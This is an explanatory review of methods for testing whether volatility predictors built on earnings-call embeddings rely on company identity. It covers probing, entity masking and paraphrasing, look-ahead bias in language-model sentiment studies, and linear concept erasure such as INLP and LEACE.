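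With only one or two earlier calls, the company average is noisy, so mixing it with a broader average is safer. The formula for combining a company's past volatility with the overall mean also works here. In the OpenAI embeddings, the variance between companies is about twice the variance within them, so the average of k earlier calls should get a weight of about 2k/(2k + 1), and the overall average should get the rest. The weight on the company average is then about two-thirds for one call and eight-ninths for four.

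### What the two probes imply together

Each probe can succeed or fail, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Company identity readable? | New content readable? | What this implies for a predictor using the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | It could use identity, news or both. The probes can't show which. |
| yes | no | It would struggle to use the news, so accurate forecasts probably come from identity or lasting attributes. |
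| no | yes | It could use the news but would struggle to look up company averages. Industry or date could still be a shortcut. |
| no | no | Accurate forecasts must come from something else, such as industry or date, or the probes are too weak. |

Yu and colleagues' interpretation would have the most support if probes could recover the company from an embedding but not the news. Their published results don't distinguish this case from one where probes could recover both. A probe for the company alone can't either, since it would succeed in both cases.

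A content probe can fail because the information is hard to extract, even if the embedding contains it. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) tested whether probes could tell from the embeddings of two sentences whether the sentences mean the same thing. Linear probes stayed near chance however much training data they had. Networks trained on the same embeddings could approach the performance of a model that processed both sentences together, but they needed forty times as many examples. Yu and colleagues' predictor has a hidden layer, so a fair test of what it could use should include a probe with the same structure, as well as the controls for memorisation.

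The bag-of-words probe is more informative here than it was for naming companies. Suppose a probe on word counts, after the same subtraction of company averages, predicts guidance cuts with an AUC of 0.90, while a probe on the embeddings reaches only 0.60. Then the transcripts contain the news in a simple form, but the embeddings have lost it or made it hard to extract. If both probes score 0.50, the labels may be wrong or the training set too small.

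Small samples could easily hide a real signal in DEC. If companies cut their guidance in 10% of calls, the 2023 test set would contain only 36 cuts. The standard error of the AUC would be about 0.05 for a probe that performs at chance, so an AUC of 0.60 would be only about two standard errors above chance. The researcher could get a more reliable result by testing on several years in turn, each time training only on earlier calls.

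### Present in the embedding, or used by the predictor

A successful probe shows that information is available, but a predictor may still ignore it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help the model choose an answer. They trained another version on the same number of ordinary pairs, with mixed tenses.

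They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in each model's sentence vectors. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.79% of the time when tense had been useless in training, and 82.93% when it had varied. Guessing would give 50%. The probe's success is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model needed tense for its task.

Much of the information came from the word vectors the models started with. In a separate comparison on the full training data, the probe's accuracy was 82.48% when the model started with pretrained word vectors and 61.40% when it started with random ones. Ravichander and colleagues also trained a network on artificial strings of letters, half of which had the letter "c" inserted at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance.

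The difference between an embedding containing company identity and a predictor using it is even clearer for earnings calls. The embeddings exist before anyone trains the volatility predictor, and the probe doesn't involve that predictor. The probe's score would therefore be the same whether the predictor relied entirely on company identity or gave it no weight. The score would also stay the same if the researcher replaced volatility with daily returns, although identity is much less useful for predicting those. Tang and colleagues make the same distinction in their study of search models, calling the presence of an identity signal "a prerequisite for, not proof of" its effect on the results.

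Probing the predictor's hidden layer examines a step closer to the forecast, but it has a similar weakness. An untrained layer of 512 units with random weights would probably keep 90 well-separated companies distinguishable, so a probe could identify the company from that layer before the predictor had learned anything. If the probe failed, that would be more informative, because the forecast is computed only from that layer's output.

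Comparing the probe's weights with the predictor's is unreliable too. A probe may give one coordinate weight only to cancel noise in another. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments, the probes' weights pointed in quite different directions from the differences between the two classes of vectors, with median cosines of 0.30 or less. Two linear models could therefore rely on the same information and still have very different weights. A more direct test is to remove the identity information and see whether the forecasts change.

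## Removing identity from the text

Researchers can remove identity information by editing the transcript, then embed the edited version and compare its forecasts with those from the original. They can also alter the vector directly, but a text edit lets anyone read what changed.

### Four edits to one passage

Suppose Northgate Air, the invented airline, opens a call by saying, "Good morning from Northgate Air, ticker NGA. Danish inspectors have grounded twelve of our Skylark jets, which will cost us $40 million this quarter. Maria Lund will now cover fuel, fares and fleet."

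| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Mask the name and ticker | Good morning from COMPANY, ticker CODE. Danish inspectors have grounded twelve of our Skylark jets, which will cost us $40 million this quarter. Maria Lund will now cover fuel, fares and fleet. |
| Mask all named entities | Good morning from ORG_1, ticker ORG_1. GROUP_1 inspectors have grounded NUMBER_1 of our PRODUCT_1 jets, which will cost us NUMBER_2 DATE_1. PERSON_1 will now cover fuel, fares and fleet. |
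| Paraphrase until a second model cannot name the company | A regulator has taken part of the company's fleet out of service, which will raise costs in the current period. The head of finance will now discuss expenses, prices and equipment. |
| Swap the name and ticker | Good morning from Westmere Air, ticker WMA. Danish inspectors have grounded twelve of our Skylark jets, which will cost us $40 million this quarter. Maria Lund will now cover fuel, fares and fleet. |

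Masking the name and ticker leaves every other word unchanged, which preserves the news but also most of the identity cues. A predictor trained on earlier Northgate calls could still identify the company from mentions of Maria Lund or the Skylark.

Named entities are the names of particular people, organisations, places and products, but the software that finds them usually marks dates and amounts too. Masking everything it marks removes the names of the finance chief and the aircraft model. It also removes the size of the problem, since the passage no longer shows whether inspectors grounded one jet or fifty. The sentence structure and ordinary vocabulary stay the same, as does the habit of covering "fuel, fares and fleet" in that order.

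Placeholders could still identify companies. If the software gave each company its own code and used it in all of that company's calls, a predictor could learn the code as easily as the name. The code would then identify the company just as the random vectors do in Random(Ticker).

A paraphrase preserves only the general meaning of a passage. It can remove cues that a list of names would miss, such as the greeting and the fixed order of topics. But the amount of detail kept depends on the model that rewrites the passage, and here it replaced twelve jets and $40 million with "part of the fleet" and higher costs.

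The name swap removes less than a paraphrase does, but it is the sharpest test of whether a predictor uses the name, because it adds a false identity and deletes no news. Let f be the forecast and a the average past volatility of each company. The share of the distance between the two companies that the forecast moves is

s = (f_swapped − f_original) / (a_new − a_old)

If Northgate's average log volatility is −4.0 and Westmere's is −3.4, and the swap moves the forecast from −3.9 to −3.6, then s is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The test needs no new outcomes or retraining. But a value near zero would not rule out reliance on company identity, because the name Maria Lund still identifies Northgate. The two companies should be in the same industry, because a bank with grounded jets would be unlike anything in the training data, and that mismatch might change the forecast.

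*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* describes a broader version, which replaces identifying details with similar ones from a different text to stop a language model from connecting the text with real events in its training data. For example, Westmere's finance chief and aircraft would replace Northgate's. But if the swap includes amounts, it also changes the news.

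### Headlines that traded better without names

Finance researchers first took up masking because a language model's memory of later events can distort backtests, which test a trading rule on past data. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, measured this distortion using GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. They asked it whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price, then simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news.

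They repeated the exercise with "Blahblahblah" in place of the company's name. They used approximate string matching to find shortened names such as "Costco", and also masked up to 20 products or services per company, taken from a Google database. Some cues remained. In one headline, the procedure masked "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left "Halo Infinite", the title of a Microsoft game.

Masking raised returns inside the training period, whereas it should have lowered them if GPT-3.5's memory had been adding to profits. The table gives average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), before trading costs.

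| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped from the web, 6,723 companies | 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Scraped from the web | October 2021 to 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, 678 large companies | 2015 to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Thomson Reuters | October 2021 to 2022 | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

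The paper reports a gain of 4.37 basis points for the Thomson Reuters headlines inside the training period, but that is the difference between the two standard deviations. The difference between the means is 3.10 basis points.

Glasserman and Lin attribute the result to a "distraction effect", in which general knowledge about a company interferes with the model's assessment of a headline. For example, a headline announcing the date of Google's next results is neutral, but a model whose training data describe a good year for Google may rate it as positive. Glasserman and Lin reason that knowledge of the next day's price can only help a backtest, so if masking raises returns, distraction must lower returns by more than that knowledge raises them.

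GPT-3.5 classified a headline about Pfizer's $160 billion bid for the drug company Allergan as bad for Allergan. With Allergan's name masked, it classified the same headline as good, and the shares rose 6%. The deal collapsed six months later, which the model may have learned in training. Glasserman and Lin count this kind of hindsight as distraction, because they limit look-ahead bias to knowledge of what happened immediately after the news. After September 2021, neither set of headlines shows a significant difference between the masked and original versions at the 5% level, which they take as a sign that most of the distraction came from knowledge of the future. This evidence is weak for the Thomson Reuters headlines, because their average gain from masking was about twice as large after that date as before.

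Some of the largest losses came when the company name led GPT-3.5 to give a positive or negative answer instead of a neutral one. For the scraped headlines inside the training period, trades lost an average of 242 basis points when the original answer was wrong and the masked answer was neutral, compared with 97 when the masked answer was wrong and the original was neutral.

According to the abstract, the advantage of masking is particularly strong for larger companies, but the evidence for that is mixed. The Thomson Reuters companies have a median market value of $56.7 billion, against $2.6 billion for those in the scraped headlines, and only their gain is clearly significant. But the gain in basis points was bigger for the scraped headlines. Relative to the original return, the two gains were close, at 29% for the larger companies and 23% for the others. GPT-3.5's recommendations support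 the claim better. In the scraped data from within the training period, the companies it recommended buying had an average value of $35 billion and those it recommended selling $42 billion, compared with $18 billion for the rest. So the model recommended buying or selling more often when the company was large, and it probably had more text about those companies in its training data.

### Rewriting until a model cannot name the company

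Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic (2025) used a method they call entity neutering. A language model masks the identifying terms and paraphrases the rest, and the process repeats until an independent language model can't identify the company. After they applied the method to more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other models identified the right company no more often than chance.

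Among articles that no model identified, sentiment readings of the original and neutered text agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well. Engelberg and colleagues treat the remaining difference in predictive power as an upper bound on look-ahead bias.

The agreement figure covers only the articles that the procedure neutered successfully, and those may be the ones in which the news depended least on who the company was. High agreement can also occur by chance when one reading is very common. If two readers working independently each called 80% of articles neutral, 10% good and 10% bad, they would be expected to agree on 66% of them.

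Earnings calls are harder to neuter than news articles, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found when they compared two methods. The first uses spaCy, a widely used language-processing library, to replace every named entity with a placeholder. The second follows Engelberg and colleagues, with GPT-4o-mini as the rewriting model:

1. The model masks identifying terms.
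2. A separate model tries to name the company and the date of the call. If it fails at both, the text is finished.
3. Otherwise the first model paraphrases the masked text.
4. The separate model tries again. If it succeeds, a new round begins with more aggressive masking, up to three rounds in all.

A guess at the company counts as correct if it scores at least 75 out of 100 for similarity to the real name, and a guess at the date counts as correct if it is within seven days of the real date.

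| | Named-entity masking | Masking and paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text behind placeholders | 18.9% | 11.5% |
| Company named correctly | 66.9% | 9.0% |
| Date named correctly | 6.0% | 2.8% |

The first row is only a rough comparison, because paraphrasing changes the length of the text. GPT-4o-mini could still name the company two times out of three even after software had masked almost a fifth of the transcript. The iterative method reduced this to 9%, which is still well above chance for a sample drawn from an index of about 3,000 companies.

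Checking whether a language model can name the company is also a lenient test when the predictor is trained on embeddings. The language model has to produce the name from general knowledge and a single call, whereas the predictor is trained on many earlier calls by the same company and can use any sign that a new call comes from it. Researchers who want to neuter texts for a predictor should therefore retrain the company-naming probe on embeddings of the rewritten calls, and stop rewriting only when that probe fails too.

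### What else the masks take away

A reader may need a company's name to interpret a text. Wu and colleagues give the example of a firm that lays off 10,000 employees. For a retailer close to bankruptcy, this suggests deeper trouble, while for a profitable technology company it may suggest tighter cost control. Masking both the firm and the number makes the sentences reporting these two layoffs identical.

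To find out how much such losses matter, they had GPT-4o-mini estimate from each call the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within a year. The main sample has 2,488 calls from November 2023 to December 2024. GPT-4o-mini's training data end in October 2023, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the outcomes, which left little memorization for masking to remove.

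Masking still made the score a weaker predictor of downgrades. A downgrade was 6.1 percentage points more likely when the score from the original text was one standard deviation higher, compared with 4.7 points for named-entity masking and 4.9 for paraphrasing. In a regression that included both the original score and a masked one, the masked score added no detectable predictive power.

Wu and colleagues then restored one kind of entity at a time to the masked text. Restoring either numbers (including dates and amounts of money) or what they call agents (people, organisations and national or similar groups) brought the figure back to 5.8 points. Restoring places gave 4.9, and restoring the remaining entities, such as products and laws, gave 5.1.

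To see what masking changed, they asked GPT-4o-mini to score each call on ten factors from S&P's rating method and to support every score with an exact quotation. After masking, the model often cited different passages. It cited evidence on a company's competitive position almost as often as before, but with named-entity masking only 34% of the original scores on this factor kept the same supporting passage. When the model found evidence for a factor in both versions of a call, its score tended to be more pessimistic after masking. They attribute about 40% of the lost explanatory power to changes in the evidence and about 60% to different readings of the same evidence.

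These findings seem to conflict with the headline study, in which masking helped, but the two studies masked different things. Glasserman and Lin hid only the company in question and its products, and left amounts and other firms' names in place. They had tried spaCy but rejected it because it often missed company names and deleted important content. They also used an older model and mostly looked at dates inside its training period, where hindsight could distract the model.

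Wu and colleagues also tested 52,716 headlines, all from after the cutoff. Named entities made up 38% of the words, twice the share in calls. When one regression included both sentiment scores and standard controls, the coefficient was 0.314 for the original headlines and 0.131 for the anonymized ones. In separate regressions with the same controls, the two scores explained returns about equally well.

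### The volatility result

In one of the smaller tests in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score how uncertain managers sounded on each call, then used the score to predict how much the share price later swung. They put the scores from the original text and from the text with masked entities in one regression, and only the original text's score was statistically significant, with a coefficient of 0.026 (t = 2.03) compared with 0.012 (t = 0.78) for the masked text.

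That doesn't establish that the two coefficients differ. Dividing each coefficient by its t-value gives standard errors of about 0.013 and 0.015. If the estimates were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 0.020, so a difference of 0.014 could easily arise by chance. The true standard error is probably larger, because errors in the coefficients of two similar scores tend to go in opposite directions. The masked score might also still predict volatility by itself, since its coefficient in a joint regression reflects only what it adds to the original score.

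If the gap is real, masking may have removed information about how uncertain the managers were. Or GPT-4o-mini may give higher uncertainty scores to companies it associates with volatile shares, which it can't do when it can't recognise them. This second explanation is most plausible when the target is volatility, because some companies' shares are consistently more volatile than others'.

### Lost shortcut or lost content

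Any drop in accuracy after masking is ambiguous in the same way. The deleted words may have identified the company that was speaking, or they may have been part of the news.

In the downgrade study, paraphrasing cut the recognition rate from 67% to 9%, yet it reduced accuracy slightly less than named-entity masking did. This suggests that hiding the company didn't cause most of the loss, because if it had, the more thorough method should have reduced accuracy more. But paraphrasing also replaced fewer words with placeholders, so preserving more content could have offset the effect of hiding the company better. Restoring the agents can't separate the two effects either, because company names are agents and would be restored too.

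Wu and colleagues also propose a diagnostic, the anonymization gap, for researchers who want to know how much masking has changed a given document. With R and A as the standardised scores from the original and the masked text and ρ as their correlation, it is

gap = |A/ρ − R|

When the gap was one standard deviation larger, the link between the masked score and later downgrades was about 37% weaker for named-entity masking and 24% weaker for paraphrasing. The gap shows which documents were degraded most by masking or paraphrasing, but removing a shortcut would enlarge it as easily as removing content.

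A matched-masking control can separate the effect of losing identity cues from the effect of losing text. The researcher makes a second masked version of each call, masking the same number of words but choosing ones that don't identify the company. Suppose the error is 0.26 with the original calls, 0.30 with the identity cues masked and 0.27 with the control words masked (all invented figures). Then 0.01 of the increase is due to masking that many words, and the other 0.03 is due to losing the identity cues. If the error with the control words masked had also been 0.30, the increase would not be evidence of a shortcut.

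The comparison is fairer when the control words are content words that occur about as often as the masked names and in similar parts of the call. Words drawn at random from the whole text would mostly be function words such as "the" and "and", and masking them would have little effect, so the control would be too mild. Researchers can check the selection with the company-naming probe, whose accuracy should fall when the identity cues are masked but stay about the same when the control words are masked. Repeating the comparison with many random draws of control words would show how much the error varies with the selection.

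Some details identify the company but are also part of the content. For example, a revenue figure of $94.9 billion nearly identifies the company and is also the main news of the quarter, so masking it removes both. A researcher could instead replace the figure with the percentage change from the previous year, which keeps the news and hides the company's size.

### Measuring recall directly

Masking is an attempt to keep a language model from using its memory of what happened to a company. Gao and colleagues, whose Kodak example showed such memory at work, measure it instead. For each company and date they ask, as they did for Kodak, whether the share price rose or fell, and they allow "unknown" as a third answer. Before the model produces a word, they read off the probability of each answer. Their measure, Lookahead Propensity (LAP), is

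LAP = P(up) + P(down)

It is near 1 when the model commits to a direction and near 0 when it favours "unknown". They then check whether the model's forecasts from actual text are better where LAP is high, using the regression

outcome = β₁ · forecast + β₂ · LAP + β₃ · (forecast × LAP) + error

A positive β₃ means that the forecast is more strongly related to the outcome when the model recalls more about that company and date, which suggests that the forecast relies partly on memory. Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, a forecast one step higher, such as good instead of neutral, was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. This difference was 0.067 points larger, or about a third, when LAP was one standard deviation higher. For forecasts of companies' investment spending from earnings calls, the same rise in LAP strengthened the relationship by about 12%, which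 was only just significant (t = 2.01).

Recall differs greatly between the two tasks. The model assigned near-certainty to a direction (a LAP of at least 0.95) in about 23% of headline cases but only 0.6% of earnings-call cases. Many news stories report how a company's shares moved on a dramatic day, but few report whether its investment spending rose in a given quarter.

LAP measures how firmly the model commits to an answer, even if that answer is wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore tested whether the recalled direction by itself predicts returns, and found that it does (t = 3.53). A harder problem is that LAP is probably higher for companies with heavy press coverage, whose headlines might also be more informative for reasons unrelated to memory. The interaction loses significance after the model's cutoff, as memory would imply. But the highest LAP among 7,806 cases in 2024 was below 0.0001,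 so LAP varied too little for a regression to estimate its effect reliably. A stronger test would check whether companies with higher average LAP before the cutoff still have better forecasts after it.

The test detects recall but doesn't measure how much of the forecasts' predictive power comes from it. In a conference *Discussion* (2026) of the paper, Jingyu He points out that the forecasts can still predict outcomes after the cutoff, where the interaction has disappeared, and calls for separating predictability from look-ahead bias.

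Gao and colleagues model a forecast as the best forecast from the text plus γLε, where ε is the unforeseeable part of the outcome, L is how much of the outcome the model has memorised, and γ is how far that memory enters the forecast. They argue that masking can't cure the problem because it leaves this term in place. However, the equation has no term for masking, so it doesn't specify how masking affects γ. A model that can't identify a text's company and date has less opportunity to apply its memory, and the framework in *Anonymization and Information Loss* allows γ to be smaller for masked text. One could test this by running the regression on forecasts from masked headlines. If masking works, β₃ should fall to about zero.

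### Applying the edits to a trained predictor

The evidence on masking so far comes from language models that read a text and return a score. Glasserman and Lin study sentiment, as do Engelberg and colleagues. Wu and colleagues study sentiment, downgrade risk and several other scores, and Gao and colleagues study forecasts of returns and investment. None of the results described here comes from a predictor trained on embeddings, like the one in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

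This difference affects which findings carry over. Masking a company's name could protect a language model from distraction but still leave a trained predictor with plenty of cues to the company, because the predictor learns from past calls in the researcher's own data. The amount of content lost may also differ. If embeddings capture wording better than numbers, as Yu and colleagues suggest, masking the numbers may remove little that the embeddings had represented.

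A researcher testing a trained predictor can mask the test calls alone or the training calls too. Masking only the test calls shows whether the existing predictor relies on the masked words. Its forecasts may also get worse because its training text contained no placeholders, so the control words need to be replaced with the same placeholders. Masking both sets and retraining shows whether the rest of the text is enough for an accurate forecast. But the new predictor may have switched to another cue, such as the greeting, so the original could have relied entirely on names even if the error doesn't change after retraining.

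Yu and colleagues' dataset, DEC, would suit this experiment because the results could be compared with their random baselines. If embeddings of masked calls still gave an error of about 0.264 after retraining, as the original transcript embeddings and Random(Ticker) do, the predictor would not need names and could be recognising companies by their vocabulary or their managers' phrasing. If the error rose most of the way to Random(All)'s 0.323, while matched masking left it almost unchanged, the predictor would be getting company identity mainly from names and other masked entities. The name swap would take even less computation, since it needs only new embeddings of the test calls.

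### Finding cues that nobody listed

Masks and swaps work only on cues that someone has thought of, and a list of names would not include "fuel, fares and fleet". *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such cues in text classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories.

A language model first reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It must write each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. For Northgate, the code might check whether "fuel", "fares" and "fleet" occur in that order within one sentence. Because the pattern is code, the researchers can run it on the whole dataset and get the same answer every time.

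The next step keeps the patterns associated with a particular label. In MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, the label is whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction label are almost three times as high when the word "never" is present (odds ratio 2.86). Ravuru and Srivastava test each pattern on one part of the data, correct for the large number of tests, and keep the pattern only if the association holds in the other part.

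An association in the data doesn't show that the classifier uses the pattern, so two more steps test the classifier itself. The first checks whether the classifier still predicts the associated label unusually often on texts that contain the pattern but for which that label is wrong. In the second, a language model edits the text as lightly as possible to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a separate language model judges whether the meaning is the same. If the probability of the associated label then falls significantly, the pattern counts as a cue that the classifier relies on.

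The tests on MNLI used BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models fine-tuned as classifiers. Of ten patterns, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the method found patterns that correlated with the labels but none that the classifier relied on. Testing only for correlation would therefore have overstated the problem for RoBERTa and suggested one for the film reviews where the method found none.

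The edits can change a prediction for reasons other than the pattern being tested, a problem that matched masking also addresses. When a text contains several of the patterns, the language model removes them together by default, so any of them may have caused a change in the prediction. Even a light rewrite may alter something else. Rewrites of similar size that leave the pattern in place would show how much the prediction moves for these other reasons.

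Ravuru and Srivastava did not test company texts, and their method would need some changes for earnings calls. The search for associations would use companies as labels, so that it finds patterns typical of one company's calls. The first check on the predictor would use quarters when a company was far more or less volatile than usual, to see whether the forecast stays near the company's average when the pattern is present. The next step would be to edit out the pattern and measure how far the forecast moves away from that average. Rules in code work better for fixed phrases and the order of topics than for the rhythm of a manager's sentences. If a newly trained probe can still identify the company after every confirmed pattern has been edited out, the text still contains cues that the search could not express.

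## Erasing or replacing identity in the vector

Researchers can also remove identity from the embedding itself, without listing the cues. They label each call with its company, find the directions in which the companies' vectors differ, and remove those directions. This works whether the differences come from the name, the greeting or the order of topics, but researchers can't read what they removed.

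### Projecting out one classifier at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label, here the company, from the vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, which contains the directions its weights ignore. The classifier now gives every vector the same score.
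3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

One round of erasure is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information about company identity. Suppose two invented airlines, Northgate and Westmere, each have one earnings call after a bad quarter and one after a good quarter, and each call's embedding has two coordinates.

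| Call | Original | After one INLP round | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate, bad quarter | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Northgate, good quarter | (5, 3) | (−0.4, 1.2) | (1, 1) |
| Westmere, bad quarter | (−5, −3) | (0.4, −1.2) | (−1, −1) |
| Westmere, good quarter | (−3, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The linear classifier that separates the two airlines by the widest margin has weights proportional to (3, 1). After the projection, a second classifier can still get three of the four calls right, so INLP needs another round. That round removes the only remaining direction and leaves every call at (0, 0), which also erases the difference between good and bad quarters.

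Real embeddings have more dimensions, but INLP still removes many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender associations from GloVe, an older set of word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference between the class averages protects against linear classifiers about as well as those 35 rounds, and disturbs the other relations between words less.

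### Making the averages equal

A single projection can be enough because a linear classifier can learn nothing about the labels if and only if every class has the same mean vector, as Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE*. Equal means are sufficient because, for any convex loss, including the usual ones for training classifiers, a linear classifier's average loss over a company's calls is at least its loss at the company's mean vector. So if all companies share one mean, the classifier can't beat a constant guess.

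Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. W rescales the data so it varies equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that vary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For the two airlines, the formula subtracts (u − v) × (2, 1) from a call at (u, v). The bad quarters of both companies end up at (−1, −1) and the good ones at (1, 1). This makes the companies indistinguishable and leaves the good and bad quarters as far apart as before.

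In this example, LEACE is equivalent to subtracting each company's average, which is (4, 2) for Northgate and (−4, −2) for Westmere. LEACE can be applied to a call without a company label because it estimates the company from the vector, so the guarantee covers only the data used for fitting. A linear model can almost always fit DEC's training labels perfectly, in which case LEACE subtracts exactly the company averages from the training calls. For a later call the estimate is imperfect, and part of the company's average stays in the vector.

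He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a probe performing at chance on the data used to fit the erasure is no evidence that the erasure succeeded. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to remove a document's language or source from embeddings in six collections with two to four classes each. With their main embedding model, linear probes on held-out documents had an AUC of almost 1 before erasure and between 0.58 and 0.66 afterwards, compared with 0.5 for guessing. After erasure, probes with a hidden layer still reached 0.92 for the language of Swiss court summaries and 0.88 for the source of US Supreme Court summaries.

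Incomplete erasure can still make embeddings much more useful. After erasure, searches of the Swiss summaries found the same case in another language among the top ten results 97% of the time, up from 49%.

### Erase a property and rerun the task

Erasure can also show whether a model uses a property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to erase grammatical properties from the last layer of the language model BERT, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. Because any change to the vectors can worsen predictions, the study separately removed the same number of random directions as a control. A property counts as used only if erasing it worsens predictions more than the control does.

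Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. These are the results, in per cent except for the number of directions:

| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, property erased | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
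| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The main finding is that how easily a probe could read a property did not track how much word prediction depended on it. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.09 in absolute value (p = 0.871). In the clearest case, a probe could find phrase boundaries well above chance, yet erasing them did not hurt word prediction.

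The correlation is weak evidence because it covers only six properties and uses raw probe accuracy. A probe for named entities scores 93.5%, but always guessing the most common label gives 86.1%. If readability means the probe's gain over that guess, the same table gives a rank correlation of 0.77. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a ranking, though it varies with the setting. When the target word was hidden from BERT, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than random removal did.

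INLP also makes some of these effects hard to interpret. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment for 18 parts of speech. INLP removed 360 directions and still left some of the information, while LEACE removed 17. The two methods also gave different answers about where BERT uses parts of speech, since INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random projections hurt the main task more than INLP did in two of three cases, but never more than LEACE or a projection along the class averages.

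Elazar and colleagues ran a further control, called selectivity, in which they gave the erased property back to the model as a separate label and retrained the layers that follow. If performance recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the original drop. Performance recovered fully for every property except grammatical relations and, by a small margin, fine-grained parts of speech.

### Ninety companies

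To apply amnesic probing to DEC, a researcher could fit an eraser on the calls from 2019 to 2022, apply it to the calls from 2023, and see how much worse the volatility forecasts get. LEACE would suit this better than INLP because it would remove at most 89 directions, the maximum number in which the means of 90 companies can differ. INLP can remove up to 90 directions in each round, so 16 rounds could remove every direction that the 1,440 training calls span.

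The random control needs adjusting because it moves the vectors much less than erasing identity would. On average, 89 random directions out of 3,072 hold 2.9% of the variance, whereas differences between companies hold about two-thirds of it in the OpenAI embeddings. A predictor might therefore fail after identity is erased because the resulting vectors are unlike its training data. Kiepura and colleagues match some of their comparison projections on how far they move the vectors. In DEC, a control matched this way would also remove some identity information, because the variance within companies is only a third of the total. As with masking, retraining the predictor avoids the unfamiliar inputs but no longer tests the original predictor.

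A bigger difficulty is that erasing the company also erases its industry and size. If all 90 companies have the same mean vector, then airlines have the same mean as banks, and large companies the same mean as small ones. A linear predictor would give every company the same average forecast on the fitting data, so it could not use industry to set a company's usual level either. A rise in error would not show whether the predictor had relied on the individual company or only on its industry and size. The selectivity control doesn't help, because a network with access to the company's code can learn any fixed attribute of the company, including its industry.

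Erasing in stages would separate the effect of sector from that of company. Erasing the 11 sectors in DEC would remove at most 10 directions. If erasing only the sector raised the error from 0.26 to 0.29, and erasing the company raised it to 0.30 (invented figures), the predictor would have relied mostly on differences between sectors. The reverse test would remove at most 79 directions to make company averages equal within each sector while keeping the differences between sectors. He and colleagues developed a version of LEACE that equalises averages within groups, but they tested it on images with yes-or-no labels, so its use for companies would be new.

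They also proved that when the property and the target are associated, as company and volatility are, an eraser must either destroy the linear signal for the target or leave the property readable among examples with the same target value. Suppose 20% of Northgate's quarters are volatile, compared with 80% of Westmere's, and one coordinate of the embedding is 1 in volatile quarters and 0 in calm ones. The coordinate then averages 0.2 for Northgate and 0.8 for Westmere. To make these averages equal while keeping the volatility signal, an eraser has to raise the coordinate for Northgate's calls by 0.6 relative to Westmere's. Among volatile quarters alone, Northgate's calls are then 0.6 higher, which reveals the company. He and colleagues found such leftover information in all four image models they tested, across 85 pairs of attributes.

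Linear erasure also doesn't prevent a neural network from recognising a company. If one company's erased calls lie at −1 and 1 along some direction and another's at −3 and 3, both average 0, so there is no difference in means for a linear classifier to use. A network with one hidden layer can still tell them apart by their distance from 0. Yu and colleagues' predictor has a hidden layer, so a researcher who wants to rely on LEACE's guarantee should use a linear predictor. Methods for erasing nonlinear information exist, but *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier ones offer limited guarantees, which leaves it unclear whether the information is gone or only harder to find. The paper proposes a method whose guarantees hold for the whole population under stated conditions.

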